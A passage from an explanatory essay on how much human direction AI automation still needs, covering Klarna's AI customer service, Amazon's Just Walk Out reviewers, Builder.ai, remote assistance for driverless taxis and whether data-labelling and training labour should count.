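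The compiler itself has little practical value, because GCC is free and better. Carlini meant it as a test of the models, and the test was unusually favourable because C has good test suites and a finished compiler to compare against. Most firms that want new software have neither. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed and thought that automating coding makes the design and long-term maintenance of software more important. A client who wants a new kind of program still has to decide what it should do.

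OpenAI's product is better evidence of value, since people used it every day, but weaker evidence of autonomy. Lopopolo describes the arrangement as "Humans steer. Agents execute." If the team averaged five engineers, five months of work comes to about two years for one person. The team estimated that it saved nine tenths of the time, but nobody built the project by hand for comparison, and the developers in METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be.

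### Klarna and the return of human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the standard example of AI replacing staff, and later of a company regretting it. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers settled their problems in under two minutes, down from 11, and came back with the same problem 25 per cent less often. The 700 figure measured workload, not dismissals, since outside firms employed most of Klarna's customer service agents.

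In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work flexible hours from home, so that a customer could always reach a person. The AI assistant still handled most conversations, though many reports called the change a reversal. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved the company $60 million. By then it had been handling routine questions in place of human agents for almost two years.

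Those figures come from Klarna, which had sold shares to the public two months earlier and so had reason to present its AI favourably. But they fit the trial at Alibaba, where an agent dealt with standard problems quickly and customers still liked it less. A firm can get value from unsupervised answers and still lose some customers over them, and the savings appear in its accounts long before the effect of losing those customers.

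### People behind the service

Some services sold as automatic depend on staff whom the customer never sees. Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops use cameras and sensors to work out what people take, so they can leave without queuing to pay. In April 2024 The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India helped run the system and that in 2022 they had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon rejected this account, saying that the staff mostly labelled images to improve the software, that they checked only the small minority of visits where the system was unsure, and that nobody watched shoppers live. Outsiders don't have the records to settle the number. Both sides agree that people did some checking, and if the higher figure was right, Amazon had moved part of the cashier's job to another country.

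Builder.ai, a London start-up that offered to build apps with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha, entered insolvency in May 2025. Bloomberg reported that its 2024 sales were only about a quarter of what it had told investors. The company had real AI software and also employed many developers to build customers' apps, which it did not hide. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, spoke to former employees and refuted the claim, which spread after the insolvency, that Natasha was 700 engineers in India pretending to be a machine. A more reasonable complaint dates from 2019, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much of the work its AI did.

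Driverless taxis also need people, though fewer than sceptics suppose. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise, then owned by General Motors, employed about 1.5 operations staff for each car. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, replied that cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Waymo's remote staff give guidance when a car's software requests it, for example on which lane to use around a blocked road, but the software does the driving. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any moment for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

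A single driverless taxi ride can be free of human help even though the service as a whole depends on it. If each of 3,000 cars needed help 2 per cent of the time, 60 people would be busy on average at any moment, and without them stranded cars would soon block streets. This help is a form of human direction, given in small amounts and at unpredictable times. It costs much less than putting a driver in every car, so we can't judge how much labour the cars save just from knowing that they need some human direction.

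### Does training labour count as direction?

People also shape AI systems before anybody uses them. To train an early version of the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank the system's outputs. Time reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned under $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could filter it. The newest work of this kind is physical. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day repeatedly steering a robot to pour a cup of coffee.

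There is a good case that this labour counts as direction. Contractors who rank answers decide what a good answer looks like, which is most of what specification means, and a user who types one line relies on thousands of their decisions. Flores demonstrates every movement the robot should make. A report may need no correction because people corrected many similar ones during training.

The opposing argument is that the same holds for people. The furniture maker doesn't count a consultant's schoolteachers among those who directed the market report, even though the consultant could not have written it without them. Training can also serve many uses at once. Suppose that Flores spends 2,000 hours teaching one robot, which then pours 50 cups a day for a year. His labour comes to over six minutes a cup, more than it takes to pour one by hand. If 10,000 robots learn from the same recordings, it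 comes to about a twenty-fifth of a second. The economic importance of the labour therefore depends on how widely the training is used. The labour is also a recurring expense, because companies commission new ratings for new models.

An estimate of how many people a job still needs should include only labour that has to continue. One test is what would happen if the people stopped work tomorrow. A trained model would write reports as well as before, and a harness would work until the software around it changed, but a driverless taxi that needed remote help would stay where it was. The estimate should therefore exclude training labour but include remote assistance and checking.

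Who deserves credit or pay is a separate question. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had learned from the chats of the company's best workers, who then gained least from using it. Their skill was part of the product, and the software's ability to work in later conversations without their help is not an argument against paying them for that skill.
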